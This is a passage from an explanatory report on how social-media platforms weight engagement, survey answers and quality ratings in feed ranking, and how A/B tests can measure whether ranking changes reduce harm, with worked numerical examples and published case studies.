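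### Learning weights from past experiments

An operator that has run many A/B tests can use the ones in which it kept a holdout group for months to estimate what a short-term metric is worth in the long run. Suppose three past changes had the following effects (the figures are invented).

| Change | Comments after two weeks | "Worth my time" after two weeks | Retention after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
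| 1 | +4% | −1% | 0.0% |
| 2 | +2% | +2% | +0.5% |
| 3 | −2% | +3% | +0.5% |

All three results fit the equation: retention effect = 0.05 × comments effect + 0.20 × survey effect. A 1% gain on the survey predicts four times as large a gain in retention as a 1% gain in comments. A change that raised comments by 3% and lowered survey answers by 1% would have a predicted effect on retention of 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05%, so the operator should reject it. With real data, the fit would be much rougher, and the operator would need dozens of tests or more.

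If the test group happens to contain slightly more engaged users than the comparison group, both comments and retention will look better, even if the change did nothing. Over many tests with small effects, this shared noise can make comments seem to cause retention. The operator can avoid most of this problem by splitting each group at random, then measuring comments in one half and retention in the other.

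The same archive helps in choosing a proxy metric for launch tests. Two weeks is often too short to measure retention directly. If a typical change alters retention by 0.1% and the test has a standard error of 0.3%, the measured effect will point in the right direction only about 63% of the time. A less noisy metric that has matched the long-run direction in 80% of past tests would be a better guide. YouTube's experience supports using long-run results to choose a proxy. In 2012 it switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but YouTube reported that retention rose in the long term.

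These calculations give weights for judging a launch, which differ from the weights in the ranking formula. A 1% rise in comments across the platform is a different quantity from a 1% chance that one user comments on one post. To estimate the formula's weights, the operator has to vary them directly, for example by giving random groups of users a comment weight of 8, 10 or 12 and following them for months. It can then move the weight in whichever direction helped and test again.

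An operator could look for weights that reduce reports of harassment instead of weights that raise retention, provided that its past tests affected those reports enough to measure. General well-being is a poor choice of outcome because ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Past tests also consist mostly of small changes that someone expected to help, so they offer little guidance on a change as large as removing the comment weight for a whole category of posts. An operator can learn the effects of such a change only by trying it on some of its users.

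## Adding survey answers and quality ratings to the ranking

Even well-chosen weights only affect signals already in the ranking formula. Clicks and comments are weak evidence of whether someone was glad to have seen a post, so some platforms also ask users about individual posts, pay people to rate posts, or count how often users hide them.

Item-level surveys ask a user about one item. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind the 2024 report by Cunningham and colleagues were already using them. However, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes surveys as "far from pervasive" as a ranking signal. The two accounts are compatible because the workshop brought together large platforms, while the institute also looked at small ones. The institute adds that companies often use surveys to gauge general sentiment without using the answers to rank the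 feed.

### From a few answers to a score for every post

A platform can ask about only a tiny share of what people see, so it has to predict the rest of the answers.

1. It asks a random sample. People who comment or report a lot are unusual, and some do it strategically, but nobody can volunteer for a random survey. Meta's surveys can follow any video, including one the user skipped.
2. It corrects for who answers. Users who rarely open the app are less likely to respond, so their answers need more weight.
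3. It trains a model to predict the answer from what it knows about the user and the post. Most of the inputs are existing predictions, such as the chance of a like.
4. It calibrates the model. Of all the posts with a predicted 70% chance of a favourable answer, about 70% should get one.
5. It adds the prediction to the ranking formula.

Correcting for different response rates can change a survey result considerably. Suppose a platform asks 500 heavy users and 500 light users about a video. Fifty heavy users answer, 40 of them favourably, and ten light users answer, four of them favourably. The raw result is 44 out of 60, or 73%. Weighting the two groups equally, to match the number of people asked, gives 60%. But the platform can only correct for characteristics it has on record. If annoyed users of every kind dismiss the survey, the result will still be too favourable.

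The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Workshop participants had often found large differences between how people answered "Does this post make you angry?" and how they answered a question about whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, participants had trouble getting any answers except 4 and 5. YouTube addressed this with a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Think-aloud interviews can reveal that a question is confusing, but not that nearly everyone will answer it the same way.

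One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, which means the predictions explain only 4% of the variation. Such predictions are poor for any single post but still useful across many posts. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the 10% of posts with the highest predictions will get actual answers that average about 0.35 standard deviations above the overall mean. Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy differed between topics, such as cats and politics, so its predictions could be decent on average but poor for the posts most likely to do harm.

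Models that predict survey answers mostly learn to reweight engagement predictions to match what users say. They add little information about a particular post beyond what the engagement model already captures. A publisher could therefore learn to produce the pattern of clicks and likes that usually goes with favourable answers, without pleasing users any more than before.

### The interest survey on Facebook Reels

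In January 2026, Meta described a survey model for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Every day Meta asks a random set of users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It converts the five-point answers to yes or no and trains a small model on them. Meta compared this model with the rules it had previously used to guess users' interests.

| Measure | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
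| Accuracy (share of all guesses that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that users confirmed) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of actual matches that the method found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that users considered about 39% of the videos a match. Always guessing "no match" would have been right 61% of the time, so the old rules were a very weak baseline. The figures also imply that the correlation between guesses and answers rose from about 0.14 to 0.41. That is well above the 0.2 from the workshop, although correlations for a yes-or-no answer and a full scale aren't strictly comparable.

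In the final ranking, Meta modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and moves down those with low predicted interest. In candidate generation, it uses the predictions to help rebuild each user's profile of interests, and so changes which videos reach the ranking.

In an A/B test with over 10 million users, the number of high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and integrity violations (content that breaks the platform's rules) fell by 0.34%. Meta's post doesn't give the length of the test or margins of error, which matters most for the drop in violations because it is so small.

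### Asking whether users will return

Bakhshi and colleagues tested a survey question on eight people. It asks users how likely they are to come back for more posts like the one they have just seen. Meta then collected 63,708 answers to it in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Separate samples answered either the interest question or "Was this video worth your time?"

The team first checked which answers helped predict whether a user would watch videos the next day. A model with detailed data on past behaviour, but no survey, was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the "likely to return" answer raised this to 83.0%. Neither of the other answers made a significant difference. For users with little history on the platform, the new question also raised the chance that the model ranked someone who returned above someone who didn't, from 0.63 to 0.70.

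That analysis used people's real answers. A live feed has to predict those answers, largely from past behaviour, so infrequent users may gain less than these results suggest. In its post on Reels, Meta lists sparse user histories among its unsolved problems.

The team then put predicted answers into the ranking of a video feed. With p as the predicted chance of a favourable answer, the rule is:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed boost α to the video's score;
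- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p);
- otherwise, leave the score alone.

For example, take α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, with three invented videos.

| Video | Score before | p | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The order changes from A, B, C to C, B, A. The team chose the upper threshold so that 80% of boosted videos would deserve the boost. It accepted being right about only 60% of demotions, so about two in five demoted videos would have got a favourable answer (ignoring neutral ones). Viewers barely notice these errors, but the videos' creators might.

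The A/B test lasted 14 days.

| Metric | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" clicks | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |
| Negative feedback | −1.53% | −1.62% to −1.43% |
| Reported content | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |
| Ratio of reports to likes | −0.83% | −0.90% to −0.75% |
| Skip rate | −0.19% | −0.27% to −0.10% |
| Like rate | +0.17% | +0.07% to +0.27% |
| Communication activity | +0.05% | +0.01% to +0.09% |
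| Sessions per user | +0.03% | +0.004% to +0.056% |

The paper's table labels these figures as percentage changes, while its text describes them as percentage points. Percentage changes make more sense, because sessions per user is not a percentage, and reported content could fall by 1.36 points only if users had been reporting more than 1% of what they saw. On that reading, the gain in retention is three sessions in every 10,000, and its 95% interval nearly reaches zero.

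In their 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues presented the question as a way to capture longer-term intentions and satisfaction. They kept "Long-Term User Value" in the title of the conference version, published in May 2026, but limited their claims to next-day return and a two-week test. They also conceded that the results don't establish any longer-run value to users.

This is still progress since 2024, when Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that adding survey predictions to a ranking helps retention. Several platforms had, however, told them privately that at least one of their models correlated with retention.

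### Quality ratings

Satisfaction surveys can miss problems such as inaccuracy, because viewers can't always judge the quality of what they see. Someone who enjoys a video about a miracle cure may say in a survey that it was worth their time. A quality rating scores the item itself, regardless of who is watching, so it can cover these problems.

Platforms add quality ratings in much the same way as survey answers. Raters follow written guidelines to label a sample of items, and a model then predicts the label for everything else. Google's guidelines for search raters run to about 200 pages, according to Jonathan Stray, one of the workshop's organisers. Hendrix (2024) interviewed him and Ravi Iyer, formerly of Meta, in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. YouTube predicts which videos are sensationalistic and which are authoritative, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post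 shares knowledge or advice. Some scores don't need raters, such as the amount of organic traffic a website gets, which Facebook has used on the theory that a site people visit only through Facebook is probably not very good.

Quality scores can measure very different things, so an operator has to check what a given score covers. Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, uses a model trained on human ratings to predict how good each picture looks. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes how Pinterest uses this score to match images with search queries. A photo can score well on looks and still promote a dangerous diet. Sill, a news aggregator that the Knight-Georgetown Institute gives as an example of quality-based ranking, counts how often people in a user's network have shared a link. This is an engagement metric, although limiting it to people the user chose to follow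 may well improve it.

Platforms want such scores because engagement and quality often conflict. Facebook found in 2020 that users considered posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, "bad for the world" more often than the average post. Workshop participants thought the conflict was worse for political and health content.

Some evidence suggests that quality scores reduce exposure to harmful material. When researchers gave some users chronological feeds in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ordinary feeds used quality scores as well as engagement predictions, and engagement predictions alone seem unlikely to have reduced views of such sources. However, the experiment changed the whole ranking at once, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the quality scores.

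Human labelling takes a lot of work, according to Social Media Today's account of a guide that Pinterest helped write. Workshop participants expected generative AI to make it cheaper and faster, but left open how to do this while keeping humans involved in decisions about individual posts. In the Twitter audit, GPT-4's labels gave much the same results as readers' own judgements, which suggests that language models can do at least some of the labelling. A model also needs to rate each post only once, however many people see it. But a model that misreads satire will repeat the mistake across the whole platform, rather than spoiling one label as a human rater would. Publishers could also run drafts through a similar model until they get a good score.

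### Hides, dislikes and reports

Hiding a post takes one click, often on a button on the post itself. Stray considers this one of the few successful user controls, partly because the clicks agree well with survey answers that cost far more to collect.

Facebook's 2022 "dislike" model, described in the section on user controls, predicts these clicks. It reduced inflammatory content and raised the share of favourable answers on whether posts help people understand political issues (+3.9%) and lead to useful political discussions (+4.3%). These gains are notable because engagement seems to work worst as a proxy on political posts.

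The main weakness of hides and reports is that people also use them for bad reasons, such as dislike of the group the author belongs to. Facebook partly reduced this problem by looking for accounts that drew negative reactions from many different kinds of people. Using that signal improved users' answers on whether content was high quality by more than 2%. Another option is to give each user a trust score, so that reports from people who abuse the feature count for less. LinkedIn uses reports more cautiously, to decide which posts its human reviewers check first.

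### Less harm or just a better proxy?

Meta judged its survey models largely by retention. Every use of the Reels model that Meta describes raised the company's top retention metrics, and Meta developed the "likely to return" question to predict return visits. Retention is also a proxy, so some of the improvements may have little to do with reducing harm.

The strongest result on harm comes from a 15-day test in 2020. Facebook added predicted "worth your time" survey answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The details come from leaked documents, but the result is a real check because it measures something other than survey answers.

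| Test | Result | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Reels interest survey | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Better proxy |
| Reels interest survey | Engagement +5.2% | More use, which could be good or bad |
| Reels interest survey | Integrity violations −0.34% | Very slightly less harm |
| "Likely to return" | "Not interested" clicks −2.6% | Better proxy |
| "Likely to return" | Reported content −1.36% | Probably slightly less harm |
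| "Worth your time" on political posts, 2020 | Misinformation views −12% | Less harm |
| "Dislike" model, 2022 | Viral inflammatory content −8 to −10% | Less harm |

The Reels ratings come from the same kind of survey that trained the model, so they show that the model works as intended but not that its goal is worthwhile. Similarly, the "likely to return" model uses negative feedback as an input, so one would expect "not interested" clicks to fall. Reports of content are a more direct measure of harm, but people report spam and things they merely dislike as well as abuse. The paper's results table lists only statistically significant changes, so a reader can't tell which other metrics the team checked.

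The rise in engagement raises concerns about compulsive use, because a feed that matches people's interests better is harder to put down. Meta reports no measure of harmful use, such as sleep or regret, for either test.

The "worth your time" question, which was behind the 12% fall in misinformation, was one of the two that failed to predict next-day return. A company that picks survey questions by their effect on retention would have little reason to keep it. Users' average answers to "worth your time" and "likely to return" on similar content have a correlation of 0.63, so a "likely to return" model probably demotes some of the same posts. But nobody has published a comparison of the two questions' effects on misinformation.

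Facebook has chosen a survey question for reasons other than retention. Former employees say it picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. This is a sensible way to choose, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can also try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. The people who answer then don't know what their answers are being used to support.

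The older results are also much larger than the new ones. One possible reason is that Facebook applied its 2020 model to political posts, where misinformation was concentrated, while the Meta tests covered a general video feed. The measured outcomes also differ, and a feed that already has good filters has less left to remove. Still, I would not expect a general satisfaction survey to reduce a specific harm much unless the operator targets that harm.

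Companies argue that users and platforms want the same thing. Bakhshi and colleagues argue that designing around users' intentions can resolve the old trade-off between growth and responsibility. Stray argues more modestly that people who keep returning to a product for years are probably getting something out of it, and that some companies don't know that better content would help them keep users. Facebook's long experiment with fewer quality terms supports this for clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show ads, because switching off those two terms had the biggest effect.

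Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, replies that "the dominant terms in ranking are still engagement". Quality scores and surveys are added to the formula, as with the "modest boost" on Reels. He also notes that the Facebook experiment took two years to show a benefit, and few teams will accept worse numbers now for a gain two years away.

Both sides could be right about different harms. Better surveys should help with harms that drive users away, but not with content that viewers enjoy and that harms other people.

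### Surveys that stay out of the formula

Platforms can also use survey answers to test ranking models. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Pinterest asks users about qualities such as inspiration and personal relevance, and uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch and to diagnose problems with existing ones. Answers used this way are harder to game because a high predicted answer doesn't directly raise a post's position. The institute gives no figures for how much Pinterest's feed improved.

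Pinterest uses some stated preferences in its ranking. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* reports that users can choose a body type, hair pattern or skin tone to see more often.

The dating app Hinge asks people who have matched whether they met in person and how the date went. The answers measure the app's goal more directly than any question about a profile could. Few feeds have such a clear outcome to ask about, but a platform that recommends recipes could ask users a week later whether they had cooked them.

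### Volume, languages and upkeep

Survey answers are scarce even on huge platforms. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou shows on about 0.5% of video views. Users click on fewer than 2% of those surveys, which yields less than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, a service with a million views a day would need almost two years to collect as many answers as Meta's "likely to return" survey. Showing the survey more often would collect answers faster, but frequent surveys annoy people.

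Survey answers are so few that they tend to have little effect in ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore gave the survey its own small set of parameters. Behavioural data can't change these parameters, and training on the survey question alone can't change the main model. A further training step uses pairs of videos with different answers to shift the main ranking toward the video that satisfied the user. In seven-day tests on two parts of the platform, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%, while watch time rose by about half a percent. These results again show improvement on a better proxy, but they don't show that harm fell.

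Kuaishou's survey appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. Answers are better informed as a result, but the model gets no survey answers about videos that people reject at once. The team also checked the survey by showing that satisfied users engage more than usual and dissatisfied users less. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a survey whose results matched engagement completely would add no information.

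The model has stayed in use. *DrEM* (August 2026) tried to improve it and one other production system, and found the largest gains in predictions of rare actions, where noise is worst.

Language is a manageable obstacle, at least for a large company. Meta ran its return survey in 18 countries, and a 2019 Facebook model that predicted whether users would call a comment high or low quality reportedly worked well in languages other than English. Someone still has to check each translation, and less widely spoken languages will produce fewer answers to train on. Some topics may also have too few answers. If a model predicts answers about politics poorly, the operator needs to ask more people about political posts.

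A survey model that takes the main model's predictions as inputs can drift whenever engineers change the main model, so the operator has to keep surveying users and keep retraining and recalibrating the survey model. Meta collects thousands of survey answers every day for Reels.

Small platforms have the hardest time adding survey answers to their ranking. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes the experience of the team behind POPROX, a news recommender for research. Surveys matter to the team because some readers rarely click, which leaves little behaviour to learn from. To keep the surveys short, the team measures each quality with a single question from an established scale, and it has been looking into whether it needs to reward people for answering. A few hundred answers are enough for a service of that size to compare two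 versions of a feed roughly, but probably not to train a model that predicts everyone's answers. Hide buttons and a language model's quality ratings are likely to be more realistic ranking signals, and the service can keep the survey for checking them.

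## Testing whether a change reduces harm

Meta designed the experiments in the previous section mainly to test whether a survey model was a better proxy, so they produced little evidence about harm. A test of harm is also an A/B test, but it must measure a different outcome and usually needs more people and more time.

### Planning the test

1. Name the harm and its measure in advance. "Less harassment" lets a team pick whichever number improved. "The share of users aged 13 to 17 who report unwanted sexual advances in the past seven days" doesn't. If a team checks 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false positive.
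2. Choose the unit. Most tests randomise individual users. If a harm passes between people, the operator may have to randomise whole friendship groups, schools or regions.
3. Choose the length. Most industry tests last two weeks or less, according to Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows a smooth exponential curve, only 28% of it has appeared after two weeks.
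4. Set guardrails. "No significant worsening" is a poor rule because a small test will rarely detect any worsening. The whole 95% range should lie within the limit.
5. Compute the sample, allowing for people who won't answer a survey.
6. Keep a holdout group on the old version after launch. If the change protects people, the holdout group goes without that protection, so it should be small and the operator needs a rule for ending it early.
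7. Check subgroups and the most exposed users. Select the latter by what they saw before the test, because the change itself affects what they see during it. YouTube has adjusted its recommender specifically to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it.
8. Write the decision rule beforehand. For example: launch if reported advances fall, the 95% range excludes zero and every guardrail holds; extend the test by six weeks if the range includes zero; otherwise stop.

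### The ladder of outcomes

A change in ranking immediately affects what people see, and may later affect their lives. Cunningham and colleagues report how easily platforms have changed each kind of outcome.

| Outcome | Example | Typical result of a ranking change |
|---|---|---|
| Content seen | Share of views going to posts with nudity | Moves almost mechanically with the weight on a nudity classifier |
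| Reported experiences | Whether someone was bullied in the past week | Often moves measurably |
| Satisfaction with the platform | Overall rating of the product | Usually moves too little to detect |
| Well-being and attitudes | Life satisfaction, affective polarization | Usually moves by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months |

Effects shrink because each outcome also depends on things outside the feed. A person's well-being depends on their health, work and family, and someone who sees less hostility on one platform may still meet it on another. Suppose a new formula lowers exposure to hostile posts by 0.3 SD, each 1 SD drop in exposure reduces bad experiences by 0.3 SD, and each 1 SD drop in bad experiences raises well-being by 0.3 SD. Bad experiences then fall by 0.09 SD, but well-being rises by only 0.027 SD, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the 51st percentile.

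When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being didn't measurably change. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers, but that raising their general well-being was quite difficult.

Users' reports of their experiences are often the best main outcome, because they are closer to harm than a count of posts and a test of realistic size can detect changes in them. They don't work for every harm. If the concern is that a feed makes people dislike their political opponents, the operator has to measure that attitude, even if it changes very little.

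### Surveys of bad experiences

Meta has run a recurring survey on Facebook and Instagram, called TRIPS (Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey), about problems such as bullying, nudity and misleading content. Users can answer that they experienced a problem in the last seven days, longer ago, or not at all. Meta counts only the first answer. The second is there so that people are less tempted to report an older incident as recent.

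Meta also asks how intense the experience was. In 2020 Instagram found that its recent changes had made the bullying users reported less severe but no less common, an improvement that a simple count would not have shown.

Such surveys cover experiences that reports and rule-based classifiers miss. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023) contains evidence that Bejar gathered as a consultant to Instagram. In a 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg, he wrote that only about 1% of users who had a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram took the content down in 2% of those cases. He also described a comment on his teenage daughter's post about cars, "Get back to the kitchen", which upset her but was far from breaking any rule.

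That summer Instagram had surveyed almost 240,000 users in more detail, in a survey called BEEF (Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework), according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). Slides by Instagram (2024), which became a court exhibit, explain the method. To keep the survey short, Instagram asked each person about five issues drawn at random from a list of 22. It surveyed ordinary users and a holdout group that had not received its well-being teams' changes from the first half of 2021. It chose the sample size to detect a difference of one percentage point.

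Users with the changes were significantly less likely to report disturbing violent images or trouble posting, and significantly more likely to report worries about data privacy. Those were the only significant differences described in the slides, a modest result for half a year of work by several teams. However, the survey could easily have missed smaller gains that matter, since a drop of one percentage point in an issue that affects 5% of users would remove a fifth of all cases.

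The survey's best-known figures also need careful reading. In the past week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of their five issues, but the list included app crashes and too many ads, so this isn't a rate of serious harm. Bejar's email said that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances that week, but he later explained that the age figures covered only people who had reported some bad experience. Those people made up 54.1% of the age group, so the share of everyone that age is 0.244 × 0.541, or about 13%, the figure in Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*. That share is still alarming, but a team that compared 24.4% with a later, correctly calculated 13% would wrongly conclude that the rate had nearly halved.

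People outside the companies can run surveys too. The USC Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) began with a nationally representative panel of 1,965 Americans. The center asks users of each platform whether, in the past 28 days, they had an experience there that affected them negatively, saw content they considered bad for the world, felt a meaningful connection with others or learned something useful.

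Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* found that by January 2025, 33% of X's users and 25% of Facebook's reported seeing content they considered bad for the world. No platform's rate of such reports had changed significantly since March 2023. Reports of negative personal experiences had clearly fallen only on Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network.

The index can compare platforms, which no company's internal survey can do, but it is too coarse to test a single ranking change. For Nextdoor, even a rise of 7.9 points in useful learning was within the margin of error. The index also has no control group, so a change in its results could come from an election, new users or the departure of unhappy ones. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*, took a similar approach with 482 teenagers and included sleep, which most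 platform tests omit. Among TikTok users, 42.8% blamed the platform for disrupted sleep, compared with 28.3% among Instagram users.

### How many people a test needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. The last column of the table applies to a test that also uses a baseline measurement, as explained below.

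| Effect (d) | People per group | With a baseline correlated at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 8,900 |
| 0.01 | 156,800 | 80,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. The formula also works for yes-or-no answers. If 10% of users report an experience, the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so a change of one percentage point is 0.033 SD, and detecting it requires about 14,100 people per group.

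A baseline measurement reduces the sample a test needs, because much of the variation in an outcome comes from lasting differences between people. If researchers ask the same question before the test and adjust for the answer, they need only 1 − r² times as many people, where r is the correlation between the two answers. At r = 0.7, this reduces the sample by 49%. Baselines help most with stable attitudes, and for an occasional experience with r = 0.2 they reduce the sample by only 4%.

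Researchers can also pool the results from several versions of a change to detect smaller effects. Suppose three new formulas, all meant to reduce hostility, are each tested on 6,000 people, while another 18,000 people keep the old one. Comparing one new formula with the old one can detect an effect of about 0.042 SD. Pooling the three lowers this to about 0.03 SD. The pooled result is an average, so it can't identify the best formula, and one bad formula can hide the benefit of two good ones. Pooling suits experiments that test several ways to reach the same goal, such as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which the next section covers.

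These numbers refer to people who answer. If 2% of users respond to a survey in the app, getting 17,400 answers per group means inviting 870,000 people to each. Paying a recruited panel is often more practical. Uneven dropout is a worse problem than a low response rate, because a change that drives the unhappiest users away will make the remaining users look happier.

Testing a change only on the users it is likely to affect can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. Suppose a change improves well-being by 0.1 SD for the 5% of users most exposed to diet videos and does nothing for anyone else. The average effect across all users is 0.005 SD, and detecting it would take about 627,000 people per group. A test that recruits only the exposed users would need about 1,600 per group.

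### When short tests mislead

Short tests usually get the direction of an effect right. Drawing on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities, Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that effects rarely change sign. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time.

This is less reassuring for attempts to reduce harm, because many of them change content quality, where the exceptions cluster. Early results were in the wrong direction in two cases from the first section: YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Facebook's test of a formula with fewer quality terms.

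Facebook also tried sending people only the most relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. An experiment at Bing suggests one reason for such reversals. When Bing deliberately made its results worse, people put more effort into refining their queries, which can look like engagement. But they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

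New content can follow the same pattern. According to *PinEqualizer* (2026), Pinterest removed fresh posts from one group's feeds and an equal number of randomly chosen posts from another's, so that the feeds differed in freshness but not in number of posts. Showing fresh posts had a short-term downside but a larger long-term benefit for retention.

These cases show that short tests can exaggerate the business cost of a better feed. They don't show that harm fell, because each test measured use of the product. Nobody knows how common such reversals are. Participants in the workshop thought that published accounts overstate them because they make good stories. But platforms also tend to stop tests when early results look bad, so some changes are dropped before their results would have recovered.

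Holdout groups avoid the problem with short tests but create others. Many companies hold back all of a team's changes at once, so the result can't be credited to any one change. Engineers also keep revising a feature while the test runs, so a year-long holdout covers a series of versions. Even so, Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a few long experiments are very valuable, because they let a platform check whether its short-term metrics predict long-term results.

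### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

In 2022 a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users asked 28 celebrities to record friendly reminders, generally under 30 seconds, that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed what happened in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

From 29 April to 6 May, the platform gave these videos a small boost in the ranking for a random 10% of users, only between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the other 90%. A reminder reached 18.5% of the users with the boost and 2.3% of those without it.

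During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed 0.8–1.0% higher for the next six weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, although the platform had removed the boost.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign retrained the recommender. Before the campaign, the system rarely showed some users celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether those users would like them. The boost showed them one, and the system used their reactions as training data to better tailor their feeds. In the following weeks, the share of recommendations going to games rose by 3.9% and the share going to books fell by 2.4%. Categories popular with fans of celebrity videos generally gained the most. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking did not cover, stayed the same.

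The increase in use is well supported. Luo and colleagues treat each user's eight days as separate observations, which understates the uncertainty, but the effects would remain significant even if those days were perfectly correlated. As one would expect, people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no effect.

The explanation is less certain. If the reminders caused the whole increase, receiving one would have raised late-night use by 93%, a lot for a single short video. The researchers inferred the retraining from changes in the feeds, and some of those changes could reflect what people watch late at night. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than games. A more direct test would keep reactions to the reminders out of the training data for half of the boosted users, then compare the two halves.

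A platform that checked only whether people received the reminders would have called the campaign a success. A test of any measure meant to protect users should therefore track the behaviour the measure is supposed to change, and continue after the measure ends. The operator should also decide in advance whether the recommender may use users' reactions as input. The campaign clearly failed at its stated aim, but the harm to users is unknown because Luo and colleagues had no data on sleep or well-being.

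### What tests on individual users miss

Creators barely notice a small test. If a new formula halves the reach of angry posts for 1% of viewers, a publisher of such posts loses about 0.5% of that reach and has little reason to change. After a full launch, the publisher would lose half and might switch to calmer posts or find another way to exploit the formula. The test could therefore understate the benefit or miss a new harm.

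One solution is to divide the content as well as the users, so that each group sees only its own share of posts and creators face the full effect of the formula. Pinterest considered this and found it too expensive across all its products. A test on 5% of users would also show them only 5% of the posts, so their feed would not represent the real one well. An operator could instead launch a change in some regions before others, although regions differ and there are few to compare.

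Effects between users are also hard to measure. If people who see fewer attacks write fewer angry replies, users still on the old formula benefit too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which many young people would want a significant payment to give up Instagram or TikTok, but would pay to have the platforms removed from their whole community. A test that changes one person's access at a time can't measure the benefit of everyone leaving together.

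Randomising whole groups captures some of these effects, but it takes more people because members of a group resemble each other. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.02 between members' outcomes, the sample has to be 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98 times as large. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD then takes about 52,000 people instead of 17,400.

Even a large platform may not have enough users to test whether a change reduces a rare, severe harm. If one user in 100,000 suffers the harm during a test, detecting a change that halves the risk takes about 4.7 million people per group, and the operator has to learn of every case. A survey after the test won't reach people who quit or died because of the harm. The operator can instead measure whether the change reduces an earlier, more common step toward the harm, such as messages from unknown adults to teenagers. It can also investigate each known case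 and check whether the new version would have blocked the contact or posts that led to it.

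## Field experiments on feeds reordered to reduce hostility

A platform can test a new feed by changing the ranking formula for some users. Outside researchers can't do that, so they have worked with platforms, used settings that platforms already offer, or built tools that change a feed without the platform's help. Most of their experiments concern hostility between American political parties. They usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between a person's two ratings measures affective polarization.

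### Feeds in time order

The simplest alternative to engagement ranking is to show posts from followed accounts, newest first. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a feed like this. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. The researchers detected no change in polarization or political attitudes.

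People disagree about what this null result means. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) mentions concerns about studies run in partnership with platforms, and points out that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing. If a company toned down its ordinary feed for an election, for instance, a comparison with that feed would understate the algorithm's usual effect. Gauthier and colleagues also suspect that switching an algorithm off doesn't undo its earlier effects.

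The team tested this on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a time-ordered one. The team randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk where p < 0.05.

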